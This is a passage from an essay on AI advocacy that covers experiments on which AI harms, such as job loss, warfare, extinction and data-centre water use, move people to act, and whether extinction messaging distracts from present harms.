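If each person read about only one harm, each group had about 315 people. With roughly a quarter of them signing, two groups would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The trial could therefore distinguish the harms at the top of the list from those at the bottom more reliably than it could distinguish adjacent harms in the middle.

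Job loss is the harm people mention first unprompted, but it did little to make them act. People were more likely to act if they felt angry, were concerned for others, or saw the harm as close to their own lives. Anxiety was not linked to action. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, probably because people can picture how a weapon kills, while an abstract warning leaves them to work out how a computer program could kill everyone.

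### What one reading can show about a movement

The trial measured what people did soon after reading a text researchers gave them. It is good evidence about which subject to raise first with a stranger, and it fits the experience of the Extinction Rebellion volunteer in London who began with energy and water. It does not show whether readers still cared a month later, or whether they would have changed their minds after hearing a reply from the industry.

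Averages also hide the people who matter most to a small movement. Suppose one text makes everyone slightly more willing to sign a petition, while another persuades one in 100 people to volunteer every weekend and has no effect on the rest. The first would score higher in a survey, but a new protest group might prefer the second. PauseAI has relied heavily on such volunteers.

The result may also depend on the news. The trial took place in March, months before the surge in sign-ups to PauseAI UK that followed news of AI agents' hacking. The risk of extinction may mobilise more people when it is connected to a recent event, but this is only a guess, because nobody has repeated the trial since.

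The entrepreneur compares the trial with what campaigners have achieved. About 300 people joined the London march in February, while more than 1,800 signed a petition in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped a data centre there. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. The Pennsylvanians also opposed a specific project that someone nearby could reject. An extinction campaign might do better if it had an equally clear local decision to influence, but it is hard to think of such a decision.

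The order of the harms might differ in America, where many more people live near a planned data centre than in Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, no representative study has tested what causes Americans to act on AI.

One reply to the post shows how a campaign about extinction can put off possible supporters. The commenter thought the risk of extinction was "massively overblown" and that talking about it helped AI companies with their marketing. They would not join a movement devoted to that risk, but would join one about the harms AI is already causing. People like this could start campaigning on AI through an environmental group, as long as nobody asked them to campaign about extinction.

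### Whether one worry drives out another

Critics of AI safety have long said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, others its immediate effects on society, and others its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different dangers.

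The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems (University of Zurich, 2025).

This result is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction charge, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. The experiments were large, and the result held in both countries. But their main example of a present harm was biased AI systems, not an environmental harm such as a data centre using water in a dry district, so the result applies less directly to environmental groups than to researchers in AI ethics.

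These studies also leave out the kind of competition that campaigners complain about most. A person answering a survey can say "very worried" to every question, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a limited budget, and a Senate committee has only so many days for hearings. To test a complaint like Lehuedé's, researchers would need to study what newspapers printed and what funders paid for, and see whether coverage of one danger fell when coverage of the other grew.

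AI safety advocates have the opposite fear, that everyday concerns will push out existential risk, even from legislation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing coalition at Humans First, thought everyday problems were more likely to bring people to the issue. McCoy said that people talk about what they are feeling now, but that this "doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

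No published experiment appears to have tested whether environmental messages make people less worried about advanced AI. The entrepreneur cites research by the Seismic Foundation, covering more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Nothing connects that fall to campaigns about water or electricity, and it could have many causes, such as people getting used to chatbots.

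A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group an article about a data centre's water use, a second group an article about AI escaping human control, and a third group both, then ask everyone about both dangers. They could also ask people to divide ten hours of a legislator's time, or a $100 donation, between the two causes. The division question would matter most, because giving more to one cause would mean giving less to the other.
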